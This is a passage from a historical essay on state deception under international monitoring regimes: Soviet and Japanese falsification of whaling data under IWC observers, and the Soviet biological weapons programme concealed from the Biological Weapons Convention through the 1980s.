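Most of the Soviet conditions had some merit. Observers on only some countries' ships would have put those countries at a disadvantage, and land stations did kill whales from the same populations. The Soviet Union even got the new division of the catch it demanded, and its share rose from 20% to 30.5% in 1966. Ivashchenko and Clapham can't tell whether Soviet officials wanted the larger share, but think it more likely that they were stalling. The catches support this reading. In 1966–67 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* alone killed whales worth 1,018 blue whale units, when the limit for all three Soviet fleets together was 1,067. The Soviet Union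 had little reason to hold up a treaty over a share it ignored to this extent, and getting that share did not make it accept observers any sooner.

Other countries also contributed to the delay. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen wrote that several countries had shown a "remarkable degree of inventiveness in evading this issue". Japan had bought British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets largely for the catch shares that came with them, and refused to renegotiate the shares until everyone had accepted the observer rules and a catch limit. By 1967 the Soviet Union wanted a single scheme for ships and land stations, while the other delegations wanted separate ones. Amending the Commission's rules was also slow, and members did not accept the scheme until 1971. Canada, Iceland and Norway made their own arrangement for land stations in the North Atlantic, the *Agreement Concerning An International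 Observer Scheme For Land-Based Whaling Stations* (1972).

The delay let the Soviet fleets continue taking large illegal catches. In 1964–65, their four Antarctic fleets killed 4,489 humpbacks, 1,018 blue whales and 350 right whales, all protected by then. In each of the last four seasons before observers arrived, three fleets took between 2,134 and 2,674 blue whale units against a quota of less than 1,000. They also killed 30,828 sperm whales over those four seasons. According to *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972*, the damage to whale populations was severe by the time the scheme began operating.

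### What the observers changed

Large-scale illegal catching by Soviet fleets stopped in 1972. Observers were probably a major reason, though the new minimum length for sperm whales also left crews with less to hide.

The scheme that finally came into force had a serious weakness. The Soviet Union and Japan, by then the two main whaling countries, exchanged observers. In the North Pacific in 1972, two Japanese observers sailed on the Soviet factory ships and Soviet observers on all three Japanese ones. The observers' own governments paid them, whereas under the 1963 agreement the Commission would have paid them.

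Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell describe that summer's whaling in *New data on Soviet blue whale catches in the eastern North Pacific*. S. Imazeki, a Japanese government supervisor, was on the *Dalniy Vostok* from June to September, and M. Mizuno, an officer from a Japanese factory ship, was on the *Vladivostok*. A table in the two fleets' internal scientific report lists 17 blue whales, a protected species, that Soviet crews killed between 17 July and 13 September, including five at a single position on 22 August. Together, the two observers told the Commission about eight undersized fin and sei whales, but they reported no serious infractions.

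The blue whales were 17 to 24 metres long, so it's hard to see how anyone on board could have missed them. Crews may have kept the observers away. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, catcher crews who had killed a forbidden whale radioed the factory ship, where people distracted the observer while others cut up the carcass, which took about half an hour. Observers may also have missed whales because one man can't watch a deck 24 hours a day, or they may have seen the whales and kept quiet.

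Other voyages provide better evidence of collusion. In 2009 Mikhalev and two colleagues told the IWC's Scientific Committee that illegal whaling and false reporting had continued well after 1972, and that the international observers were complicit. The Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japanese buyers at sea during that period. Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues responded in *Implications of SC/61/IA 20* that the observer scheme had let countries choose observers with a vested interest in the whaling they were supposed to inspect.

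The exchange also gave each country a reason to fear the other's retaliation. A Japanese observer who reported a violation on a Soviet ship could expect his Soviet counterpart to look harder at the Japanese ship. Holt, the scientist from the Committee of Three, later wrote that Yablokov had told him that Japanese colleagues had unofficially described large-scale falsification by Japan's fleets, and that Soviet officials knew of it. This account is third-hand, but if it is right, each government could have exposed the other and chose not to.

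Nobody knows how much false reporting continued after observers arrived. Brownell and colleagues thought it could affect the catch record for Antarctic minke whales, and suggested finding out whether enough documents remained to settle the matter. The researchers knew of no illegal catches by the two North Pacific fleets in 1972 besides the 17 blue whales, whereas one of these fleets had illegally killed more than 4,000 whales in 1966. Even compromised observers seem to have made cheating on that scale impractical.

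### How the truth came out

Other governments learned about the earlier catches only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The evidence came from Soviet biologists who had sailed with the fleets, not from the observers.

Virginia Morell reported in Science (2009) that the KGB had made Soviet whaling scientists sign a promise never to release their data. Dmitry Tormosov nevertheless took home nearly 60,000 pages from his laboratory at the fisheries ministry, one at a time, and hid them in his potato cellar. Each page recorded one dead whale. Mikhalev gave copies of the true records to colleagues in other laboratories, and complained about the false ones so loudly that he lost his research job.

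Some people who objected to the whaling were unwilling to reveal it. Berzin, who headed the marine mammal laboratory in Vladivostok, condemned the illegal catches in reports that the authorities stamped secret. But he wrote in his memoir that he had never thought of publishing what he had promised to keep confidential. He also served as the regional censors' whaling expert and helped keep catch data from leaking. People like Berzin knew the true figures for decades without the outside world learning them, so a state can keep a secret for a long time even when many insiders are unhappy.

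Yablokov made the deception public in November 1993, six years after Soviet whaling ended, in a speech to 1,500 marine mammal scientists in Galveston, Texas. Several former Soviet biologists came forward to help Western scientists correct the record. However, some of the officials who had promoted the illegal whaling had destroyed some of the documentary evidence to keep it from coming out under Yeltsin.

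Researchers recovered most of the missing Antarctic catch figures from the biologists' own papers during the 1990s and 2000s. For the North Pacific, they needed the fleet reports that Ivashchenko later found in Vladivostok. Former fleet biologists confirmed that these reports were reliable, and researchers could ask retired whalers about anything that didn't fit. Some gaps remain, such as accurate sperm whale lengths for the North Pacific in 1970–72. Researchers learned of the 17 blue whales only after publishing their revised totals in 2013.

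The Russian government has shown much less interest than the scientists. The editors of Berzin's memoir noted in 2008 that Russian officials had said very little about the illegal catches since Yablokov's speech. The officials also insisted on reviewing researchers' interpretations of what the government called "alternative catch data".

### A test of the Japanese figures

Researchers could also use the true Soviet records to test Japan's declarations. If Soviet and Japanese fleets hunted the same species in the same waters, their catches should have had roughly the same mix of sizes.

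The false reports from Japan's coastal stations were already a reason to doubt its other figures. Kasuya's *Examination of the reliability of catch statistics* (1999) found that the reliability of the coastal sperm whale data varied by company and year. Retired staff and biologists had kept true records from some of these stations, but no such records have surfaced from Japan's factory fleets. A 1983 analysis of those fleets' sperm whale lengths in the northwestern Pacific had also raised doubts, but nobody then had trustworthy measurements to compare them with.

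*What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) supplied one for the North Pacific, using the reports from Vladivostok. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) did the same for the Southern Hemisphere, using records that Tormosov had preserved from the factory ship *Yuri Dolgorukiy*. Both studies counted the female sperm whales at least 11.6 metres long, the legal minimum until 1972.

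| Waters and years | Japan: females reported | Japan: at least 11.6 m | Soviet Union: females in true records | Soviet Union: at least 11.6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Hemisphere, 1960–71 | 5,799 | 98.1% | 5,536 | 2.8% |
| Southern Hemisphere, from 1972 | 1,665 | 9.1% | 4,153 | 4.1% |
| North Pacific, 1968–69 | 1,568 | 97.3% | 12,578 | 6.6% |
| North Pacific, 1973–74 | 821 | 11.7% | 4,366 | 2.7% |

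(The abstract of the Southern Hemisphere study gives 98.5% for the first Japanese figure, but the counts in the paper, 5,686 out of 5,799, come to 98.1%.)

The closest comparison comes from August 1969. Two Japanese fleets hunted in part of the eastern North Pacific on 14 days between 4 and 20 August, and reported 461 females, 454 of them of legal length. The Soviet fleet *Slava* worked in the same area from 1 to 20 August and killed 250 females, eight of them of legal length. Three Soviet fleets had already hunted there that summer, and the *Slava*'s scientists described the remaining whales as widely scattered and very skittish. Yet on 11 August the Japanese fleets in the North Pacific reported 115 legal females in a single day. The two Japanese fleets reported more legal females in those 14 days than the Soviet fleets found in the North Pacific all year.

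### Could the Japanese figures have been honest?

The obvious innocent explanation is that Japanese crews obeyed the rule and Soviet crews didn't. Gunners who obeyed it would have let small females go, so nearly all of their catch would have been legal.

For this to be true, Japanese crews would have had to pass over about 200,000 shorter females (some perhaps more than once) to find 5,686 of legal length. This estimate uses the Soviet records from the Southern Hemisphere, in which about one female in 36 was of legal length. The real number would probably be higher, because Soviet crews, with targets to meet, also preferred large whales.

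The Japanese figures also imply that gunners rarely mistook an undersized whale for a legal one. Only 113 of the 5,799 females were reported as below the limit, although gunners had to judge the length of a swimming whale from a moving boat. Mistakes were common enough that whalers had a word, "stretching", for covering them up in the log. The figures for males look just as odd. Japan reported that 10,433 of 10,479 were of legal length, although many of them came from warmer waters, where family groups include small, immature males. In the true Soviet records, about a quarter of the males were too short.

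Differences in hunting grounds don't explain the gap either. Female sperm whales stay mostly in warmer water, so a fleet that hunted further south would catch a smaller share of females, but both countries took almost all their females north of 50°S. In the North Pacific in 1968, Japanese crews reported 7.6 times as many legal females per boat per day as Soviet crews caught, and in 1969 they reported 9.1 times as many.

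Clapham and Ivashchenko's argument from the clustering of lengths is weaker than it appears. They call it inconceivable that 88.5% of the females in the Japanese data could measure between 11.6 and 12.0 metres. But very large females are rare, so most females above the legal minimum length are only slightly above it. In the Soviet records, 129 of the 153 legal females fall in the same range. A fleet that spared every undersized whale would therefore have produced a similar cluster. It is implausible, however, that any fleet could have been so selective.

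The other argument is that the proportion of long females in the Japanese catch collapsed once observers arrived, as the researchers had predicted. However, the minimum length fell to 9.2 metres at the same time. Gunners who had honestly been picking out the largest females could now take smaller ones, so the proportion would have fallen even without earlier cheating.

In the North Pacific, the number of long females that Japanese crews reported catching per boat per day fell by almost 90% between 1968–69 and 1973–74. This is harder to explain innocently, because crews who had really been finding that many large whales would have had no obvious reason to stop catching them. On balance, falsification is by far the most likely explanation. But these figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the observers and how much to the new rule, which left crews with fewer short whales to hide.

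It's less clear what else the Japanese fleets changed. Kasuya, who had worked as a biologist on Japanese factory ships, told the researchers that crews had probably left the numbers and sexes alone but had "certainly" altered the lengths and reproductive status of females. He said the biologists on board were not allowed to measure whales. If crews changed only the lengths, the reported whales should have yielded more oil than the ships produced. Perhaps nobody corrected for this, since people at the time noticed that Japan and other countries were getting suspiciously little oil per whale. In one exception to the pattern, Japan reported 52 females from the Southern Hemisphere in 1966, and 39 of them were too short.

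The studies establish that someone falsified the lengths, but not how high the responsibility went. Researchers have the Soviet ministry's telegrams and the inspectors' secret reports, but for Japan's factory fleets they have only the numbers and a few people's recollections. Michael Tillman, who supervised American observers at Japanese coastal stations from 1976 to 1986, accused the Japanese government of being uncooperative. He recalled that his two observers were sometimes sent to a station hundreds of miles from the right one, and were lucky to see half of the landings in a season. But the coastal stations were a different branch of the industry from the factory fleets, and obstructing observers isn't the same as ordering false records.

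The closest thing to a Japanese reply came in 1999, before either study, when Japanese members of an IWC working group stated that "Japanese pelagic catch numbers are correct". Even if they were right about the number of whales, their statement doesn't address the evidence about lengths. When the North Pacific study came out, neither The Guardian's *Japan accused of falsifying whaling data* (2015) nor Reed's *Study suggests Japan falsified whale hunting data during the 1960s* (2015) included a response from Japan.

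### The corrected record and today's checks

The IWC has accepted the true Soviet figures as its official data for both oceans. Accurate catch figures matter for current policy because scientists need them to estimate how many whales there were before the hunting, and so how far a population has recovered.

The Japanese lengths are harder to correct because no true records exist to replace them. In 2016, the reported lengths were still in the IWC's catch database, and Clapham and Ivashchenko warned other scientists not to use them in assessing whale populations. The following year, a study of changes in whale body size relied on lengths from the database. Clapham and Ivashchenko published a rebuttal, *Whaling catch data are not reliable for analyzing body size shifts* (2018). False declarations can still mislead people half a century later, even after researchers have identified them as false.

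The Commission has done much less to prevent new false reports. It has banned commercial whaling since 1986, though Norway continues under a formal objection. In 2009 Science reported that the IWC still relied on members' own reports and had no means of enforcement. In 2014 Ivashchenko and Clapham wrote that inspection was essentially the same as it had been 40 years earlier, and that only the whaling countries themselves could punish violations. Members had discussed but not agreed on a Revised Management Scheme, a set of controls for any return to commercial whaling. Japan, whose figures were the most recent to come under suspicion, left the IWC in 2019.

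DNA testing can check reported catches without anyone watching the ships. Norway and Japan keep registers of DNA samples from the whales that their crews kill legally. An outsider with access to these registers could test whale meat from a shop to see whether it came from a declared animal. Both countries refused independent oversight of the registers, on the grounds that the IWC has no authority over domestic markets. Even without the registers, genetic surveys of shops in Japan and South Korea repeatedly found meat from species that whalers had taken illegally.

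Lars Walløe, a Norwegian whale scientist, told Science that whalers don't have the same incentive to deceive as in the Soviet period, because they now hunt for meat rather than oil. He may be right that nobody would now hide catches on the Soviet scale, but Soviet crews misreported their catches in the 1970s even though their ships were selling meat to Japan.

Governments still disagree about the purpose of observers. In the North Atlantic, a separate body, NAMMCO, runs its own observer programme for hunting in national waters. According to NAMMCO's *Proposal for a revised observation scheme* (2019), most members of the responsible committee thought that observers should not have to report infringements immediately, because that was the states' job.

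## The Soviet biological weapons programme under a treaty without inspections, 1971–1989

Soviet officials falsified whaling data because they had to report to the IWC. The BWC, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, required no regular reports until 1987, twelve years after it entered into force. With no reports to falsify, the Soviet government protected its biological weapons programme by assuring other governments that it was complying.

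### What the treaty bans and what it leaves out

Article I bans germs and toxins according to their purpose. A state may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire them in types or amounts "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also may not have weapons or delivery equipment designed to use them. The treaty doesn't list forbidden germs or set fixed quantity limits, so a laboratory may legally keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. An outsider who finds the bacteria still has to determine their purpose.

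Britain proposed the first draft of the treaty in July 1969. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) says American and Soviet negotiators later removed its ban on research and its system of on-site checks. The checks were limited. According to *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament* (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991), the UN Secretary-General could have investigated an alleged biological attack on his own authority, but he would have needed a request from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, to investigate secret production or stockpiling. The draft also didn't require states to report anything. Even the full British text would probably have done little to expose a hidden factory.

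Neither superpower wanted stronger verification. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and his government didn't want to spend years negotiating inspections. The Soviet Union preferred each country to rely on its own intelligence. Sweden and some other countries asked for stronger verification but didn't get it.

A state that suspects another of cheating has two options under the treaty. Article V obliges the parties to consult each other and cooperate in solving problems, and since 1980 any party has been able to request a meeting of experts. Under Article VI, a party can complain to the Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

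Soviet officials apparently understood when they signed the treaty that violations would be hard to detect. Arkady Shevchenko, then an adviser to the Soviet foreign minister, later defected and described the debate in a memoir quoted in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996). The foreign minister wanted a treaty for propaganda. The military opposed any agreement but told the politicians to sign anyway, because "without international controls, who would know anyway?" Shevchenko was recalling the debate from exile more than ten years later, but what the military did next fits his account.

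The false assurances continued for years. In September 1986 the Soviet ambassador told a conference of the treaty's parties that his country had none of the agents, weapons or equipment banned by Article I. Two months later, according to documents that Leitenberg cites, the Politburo was discussing a proposal to destroy the Soviet stockpile of biological weapons but keep the rest of the programme. The ambassador may have believed what he said, since the foreign ministry still claimed in 1992 to know nothing about the work of the programme's main civilian organisation. His statement was still a deliberate falsification by the state, because the country's leaders knew it was untrue.

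### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

The Soviet programme began in 1928. By the late 1960s it was doing so badly that the military command considered ending it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives much of the credit for its revival to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and he thought the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicine. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would refuse to fund ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

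His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the biological programme since the 1950s. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Zilinskas says only that the leadership decided sometime between 1969 and 1971. The Russian government still keeps the documents from that time secret, and the scientists who have talked to historians were too junior to know how the highest officials made the decision.

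Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, raised the possibility that American deception had accidentally encouraged the expansion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned about these messages only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

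The timing fits, since Soviet leaders were making their decision while the messages were arriving. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of its work on anthrax. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a weaker claim from the same book, that the messages may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never stopped.

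By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He gave three reasons:

- Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages.
- Soviet intelligence never managed to find a place in the United States where the supposed secret work was going on.
- He had interviewed former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists from the programme, and what they told him pointed the same way.

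None of these reasons is conclusive. The documents date from at least 15 years after the decision, so they might well not mention an intelligence report from 1970. Soviet intelligence could have failed to find the secret American sites and still believed they existed, since a well-hidden programme would be hard to find. The interviews took place decades later, and few of the people who made the decision can have been available.

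A better reason for doubt is that Soviet leaders had many other reasons to expand the programme. According to Garthoff, whom Zilinskas quotes, a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 had already called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme, which still existed then. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, and Smirnov and Ovchinnikov both had an interest in a larger programme. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site in 1972 to see its conversion to cancer research, he complained that the visit was superficial. The false messages probably made it easier to argue for expansion, but Soviet officials would very likely have argued for it anyway.

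Some Soviet officials may have believed that the United States was cheating too. The KGB told scientists in the programme that it was, and American spending on biological defence research rose more than 500% between 1980 and 1986, which probably added to suspicion in Moscow. This might explain why the officials thought the programme was necessary, but their assurances to other countries were still false.

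### A programme inside civilian industry

The expanded programme comprised 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a large test range on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. It had four main parts:

- The Ministry of Defence, whose 15th Directorate ran about a dozen military institutes and the test range.
- Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the leadership set up in 1973, with just under 40 sites of its own.
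- The Ministry of Agriculture, whose scientists worked on diseases of animals and crops.
- The Ministry of Health, which provided research laboratories and some production plants.

Estimates of the workforce vary widely. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) gives a total of about 65,000 people, including 30,000 from Biopreparat and 15,000 from the 15th Directorate. These figures draw partly on the memoir of Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director. In 1996 Leitenberg put Biopreparat's staff at 25,000, of whom only 1,000 were scientists, and wrote that outsiders could not tell what share of them did forbidden work. American military intelligence estimated in 1994 that 6,500 to 25,000 people worked in the programme. One difficulty is deciding whom to count, because many of the same sites also made ordinary medicines.

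The programme relied more on plants that could produce weapons in a crisis than on stored weapons. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready, and together they could have made thousands of tonnes of agent within a year of receiving the order. The equipment stood idle in closed workshops, usually inside working biochemical factories, and a mobilisation plan set out how much of each agent the plants had to make. An inspector visiting one of these factories in peacetime might have found only some unused machinery next to a normal production line. An accurate declaration of stocks could also have missed most of the Soviet Union's biological weapons capability.

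Biopreparat officially belonged to the ministry in charge of the medical and microbiological industry, but its first head was a general, and its customer was the Ministry of Defence. About 150 managers ran it in 1991, many of them officers on loan from the military. It built large new institutes at Obolensk, near Moscow, and Koltsovo, in Siberia. According to a Russian newspaper report of 1992, it also set up some enterprises, including two in Vilnius, that had nothing to do with weapons and served only as cover. Other sites sold vaccines and veterinary products at home and abroad, which gave Biopreparat a legitimate reason to buy fermenters, hire microbiologists and keep dangerous germs.

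Most of the programme's scientists knew little about the purpose of their work. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 of them, describes four levels of secrecy. New recruits believed they were doing ordinary research on how diseases develop. At the second level, officials told them that their work would help defend the country against American biological weapons. They learned that they were making weapons only at the third level, and learned about particular projects at the fourth. A junior scientist could therefore have sincerely told a foreign visitor that the institute did nothing wrong.

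Foreign governments had trouble classifying these sites even when they knew where they were. The equipment was dual-use, and a biological weapons plant has few external features that a satellite could photograph. In 1963, American intelligence analysts wrote that they had found no Soviet factory mass-producing biological agents, but that existing vaccine plants could do so. Size alone proves very little, because a weapons plant and a big vaccine factory both need a lot of water and many workers. One American plant for making bacterial weapons, at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, needed two million gallons of water a day and 858 workers together with the plant that filled the munitions.

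The military institutes had a further excuse because they also developed vaccines, often in the same buildings as weapons, and the treaty allows defensive work. To prove a violation, an accuser had to show what the scientists intended to do with the results.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners. Soviet doctors counted 64 deaths. Soviet officials said the victims had handled or eaten meat from infected animals. This seemed plausible because anthrax was common in the region's livestock, and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported any human deaths.

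The first foreign report of the outbreak appeared in October 1979, in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how American intelligence assessed it. Analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military base in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet defence minister had also visited the city.

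In March 1980, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* argued that an accident at the base had released the agent that caused the disease, and that so many people had fallen ill that the base must have held more of it than any peaceful purpose required. The assessment also treated Soviet officials' public silence as odd, because they usually announced natural epidemics. The State Department agreed that the accident involved weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence that the base was still producing them.

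Moscow dismissed the charge as propaganda. The American case had a weakness, because deaths had continued for nearly two months, but analysts believed that people who inhaled anthrax spores would fall ill within days. The analysts suggested that the first victims had inhaled the spores and later ones had eaten meat from animals infected by the same cloud.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence. He pointed out that the reports contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, which he would have expected in people who had eaten infected meat, so he doubted the sources. The absence of intestinal cases could also have made him doubt the Soviet explanation that infected meat was the cause. Meselson also heard from an American professor who had lived in Sverdlovsk that April and had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists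 thought that even a leak from the base might have come from defensive research, which the treaty permits.

People who knew about another American accusation had good reason to be sceptical of the American claims about Sverdlovsk. In the early 1980s, the United States said that the Soviet Union and its allies were attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". American, British and Swedish government laboratories failed to confirm the toxin in later samples, and the yellow material turned out to be bee droppings, as Meselson wrote in a UNIDIR newsletter (1991).

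In April 1988, Soviet doctors presented autopsy data at scientific meetings that Meselson had arranged in the United States. He called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He also called for a thorough investigation, but Soviet officials still refused to let foreigners into the city.

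Meselson reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his team returned in August 1993. Local doctors showed them preserved tissue from victims' chests, which had the damage that inhaled anthrax causes. The team also interviewed families and used official documents to work out where each victim had been. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military base to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

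Contaminated meat could hardly have produced this pattern, because customers take meat home in all directions. Rediscovered experiments from the 1950s showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, which explained why the outbreak lasted so long. The American analysts had been right about the base, but they hadn't needed to assume a second wave of victims who had eaten infected meat.

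The study did not establish what the base had been doing. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from defensive work. American specialists thought the amount must have been pounds. Alibek later said that the base was producing anthrax on an industrial scale, and others from the programme attributed the leak to maintenance staff failing to replace a filter. Production moved to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan soon after the leak.

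At least the top Soviet leaders also knew that their explanation was false. Boris Yeltsin, who was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time, said in 1992 that the KGB had later admitted that military work caused the outbreak. He remembered its chairman, Yuri Andropov, telephoning the defence minister to demand that he scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin had reasons to say he had been deceived, but his story is consistent with the move to Kazakhstan.

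### The first data exchange

The parties agreed on the CBMs at the Second Review Conference in Geneva in September 1986. Sixty-three of the treaty's 103 parties attended, according to *Second treaty review conference calls for measures to strengthen biological weapons ban*. Experts worked out the details in April 1987. The parties created the CBMs by political agreement because amending the treaty would have taken a long time and might have split its members.

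Each year, governments had to report unusual outbreaks of disease. They also had to describe any research centre, whatever its purpose, with a maximum-containment laboratory, the type with the strictest protection against escaping germs, and any centre that specialised in biological defence and had a laboratory one containment level lower. For each centre, they gave the name, location, source of funds, size of the containment units and types of germs studied. Nearly 40 countries had filed by 1991.

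These rules had large gaps. Governments did not yet have to report vaccine factories, past weapons programmes or stocks of germs. They could leave a defence site off the list if it had no high-containment laboratories, and Meselson and colleagues noted that the United States had apparently left off the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The rules also did not cover standby production plants, the part of the Soviet programme that mattered most in a war, so the Soviet Union could omit them without putting anything untrue on the form.

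The Soviet Union filed its first declaration on 13 October 1987. According to Leitenberg, it listed five laboratories, all under the Ministry of Defence, in Leningrad, Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk. Meselson and colleagues, writing after three rounds of declarations, counted 13 Soviet sites: four military ones with high-containment laboratories, eight civilian ones with maximum-containment laboratories, and the military centre in Sverdlovsk. They do not say when the civilian sites first appeared. Leitenberg suggests that the civilian sites became known only in 1989, through that year's Soviet declaration and through Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat institute director who defected to Britain in October.

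The table compares several of these sites with what researchers have since learned about them, mostly from Zilinskas and Leitenberg.

| Site | Soviet declarations, 1987–89 | Role in the weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Kirov | Military laboratory | Lead institute for weapons research since the 1950s |
| Zagorsk | Military laboratory | Institute founded to study viruses and turn them into weapons |
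| Sverdlovsk | Military epidemiology centre without containment laboratories | Mass production of agents until the 1979 accident |
| Obolensk and Koltsovo | Absent from the five sites of 1987 | Biopreparat's large research institutes |
| Berdsk, Omutninsk and Stepnogorsk | Outside the reporting rules, as production plants | Standby production |

The declarations described real laboratories at the military sites but gave a false purpose for them. They even included references to papers that scientists at two military institutes had published since 1968. The Soviet Union also listed Sverdlovsk, though the rules didn't require it to. By 1987 it no longer made anthrax there, so the statement that the centre had no containment laboratories may have been true. Listing the country's most notorious site probably made the declaration look more candid than it was.

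Leaving out the civilian institutes was a different kind of falsehood. If Obolensk and Koltsovo already had maximum-containment laboratories in 1987, the declaration's own rules required the Soviet Union to list them that year, even if all their work had been peaceful. The later total of 13 sites is still at most a third of the 40 to 50 in the programme, and some of the 13 may have had no part in it.

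The first declaration did not persuade the American administration, which again questioned Soviet compliance with the BWC seven weeks later, in a presidential report of 2 December 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987). In February 1991, the administration told Congress that it welcomed the Soviet data but that they omitted some of the sites it suspected. It could identify these omissions only because it had its own list of sites, drawn from intelligence and defectors.

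The declarations identified some sites that outsiders could ask about. In 1988 the newsletter that published Meselson's article *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* urged both superpowers to open their newly declared defence laboratories to each other's scientists. But the confidence-building measures gave nobody a right to visit, and by June 1991 the Soviet government still hadn't granted outsiders' requests to investigate the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

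## Soviet and Russian declarations after the first defector, 1989 to the present

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, two years after the Soviet Union filed its first declaration. Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) dates it to late October, and the Kremlin papers Hoffman published show officials preparing for awkward questions that December. Hoffman, an American journalist, got the papers from the collection of Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee.

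Pasechnik gave his first interview three years later, in Urban's *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993). He said his institute had tested how to spread germs through the air, using harmless vaccine strains because the institute was in the middle of a city. In 1984 Biopreparat's council ordered intensive work on plague, and the scientists tried to create a strain resistant to Western antibiotics. Pasechnik knew he was working on weapons, but he said he learned only after defecting that a treaty banned them.

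American and British intelligence had collected a lot of information about the programme by the mid-1980s. But David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, wrote in *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by the London research group VERTIC, that it took Pasechnik's evidence to get senior politicians' attention.

### The private protest of May 1990

President Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989 but did not mention biological weapons. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow, Jack Matlock and Rodric Braithwaite, delivered a joint protest. They told Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, that they had information about a large secret programme.

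Some later accounts date the protest to mid-March or to 15 May. The Kremlin papers support 14 May, because Bessmertnykh took detailed notes of the meeting and Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote to Gorbachev about it the next day. The participants' memories are less reliable. James Baker, then the American secretary of state, told PBS that his government probably began raising the matter in late 1990 or early 1991. But according to Hoffman, Baker himself raised it on 17 May 1990, when he handed the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on it as they drove to a monastery at Zagorsk, the town where the Soviet military had its institute for turning viruses into weapons.

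The United States had complained before, in several protests about the Sverdlovsk outbreak and in a demarche that the State Department telegraphed to its embassy in Moscow on 19 May 1989 (*Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, 1989). In 1990, however, the two governments could draw on what a Soviet institute director had told them.

The two governments asked to settle the matter quietly. They were negotiating with Gorbachev, who was losing power at home, over the future of Germany and over nuclear and conventional weapons. A public accusation could have strengthened his opponents in the army and the KGB, who ran the programme. The two governments later protected Boris Yeltsin in the same way. In January 1993 a British minister told Parliament that the exchanges had been confidential and that he had no plans to publish them (Hansard, 1993).

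Secrecy made it easier for the Soviet government to let foreigners in, since it didn't have to admit anything publicly. But it also kept the best evidence against the Soviet declarations from the other parties to the treaty, who were receiving the same declarations. CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of documents, lists a background paper on compliance from the treaty's September 1991 review conference, to which the Soviet Union and four other states contributed. By then British and American experts had been inside four Soviet institutes, and their governments had published nothing about what they saw.

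### How Soviet officials wrote their denial

The Soviet government had argued about what to admit before the protest. In December 1989 senior officials discussed the Sverdlovsk outbreak and decided to keep saying that it had natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that was slightly more open. It proposed telling the West that an investigation was under way and exchanging some information with the United States.

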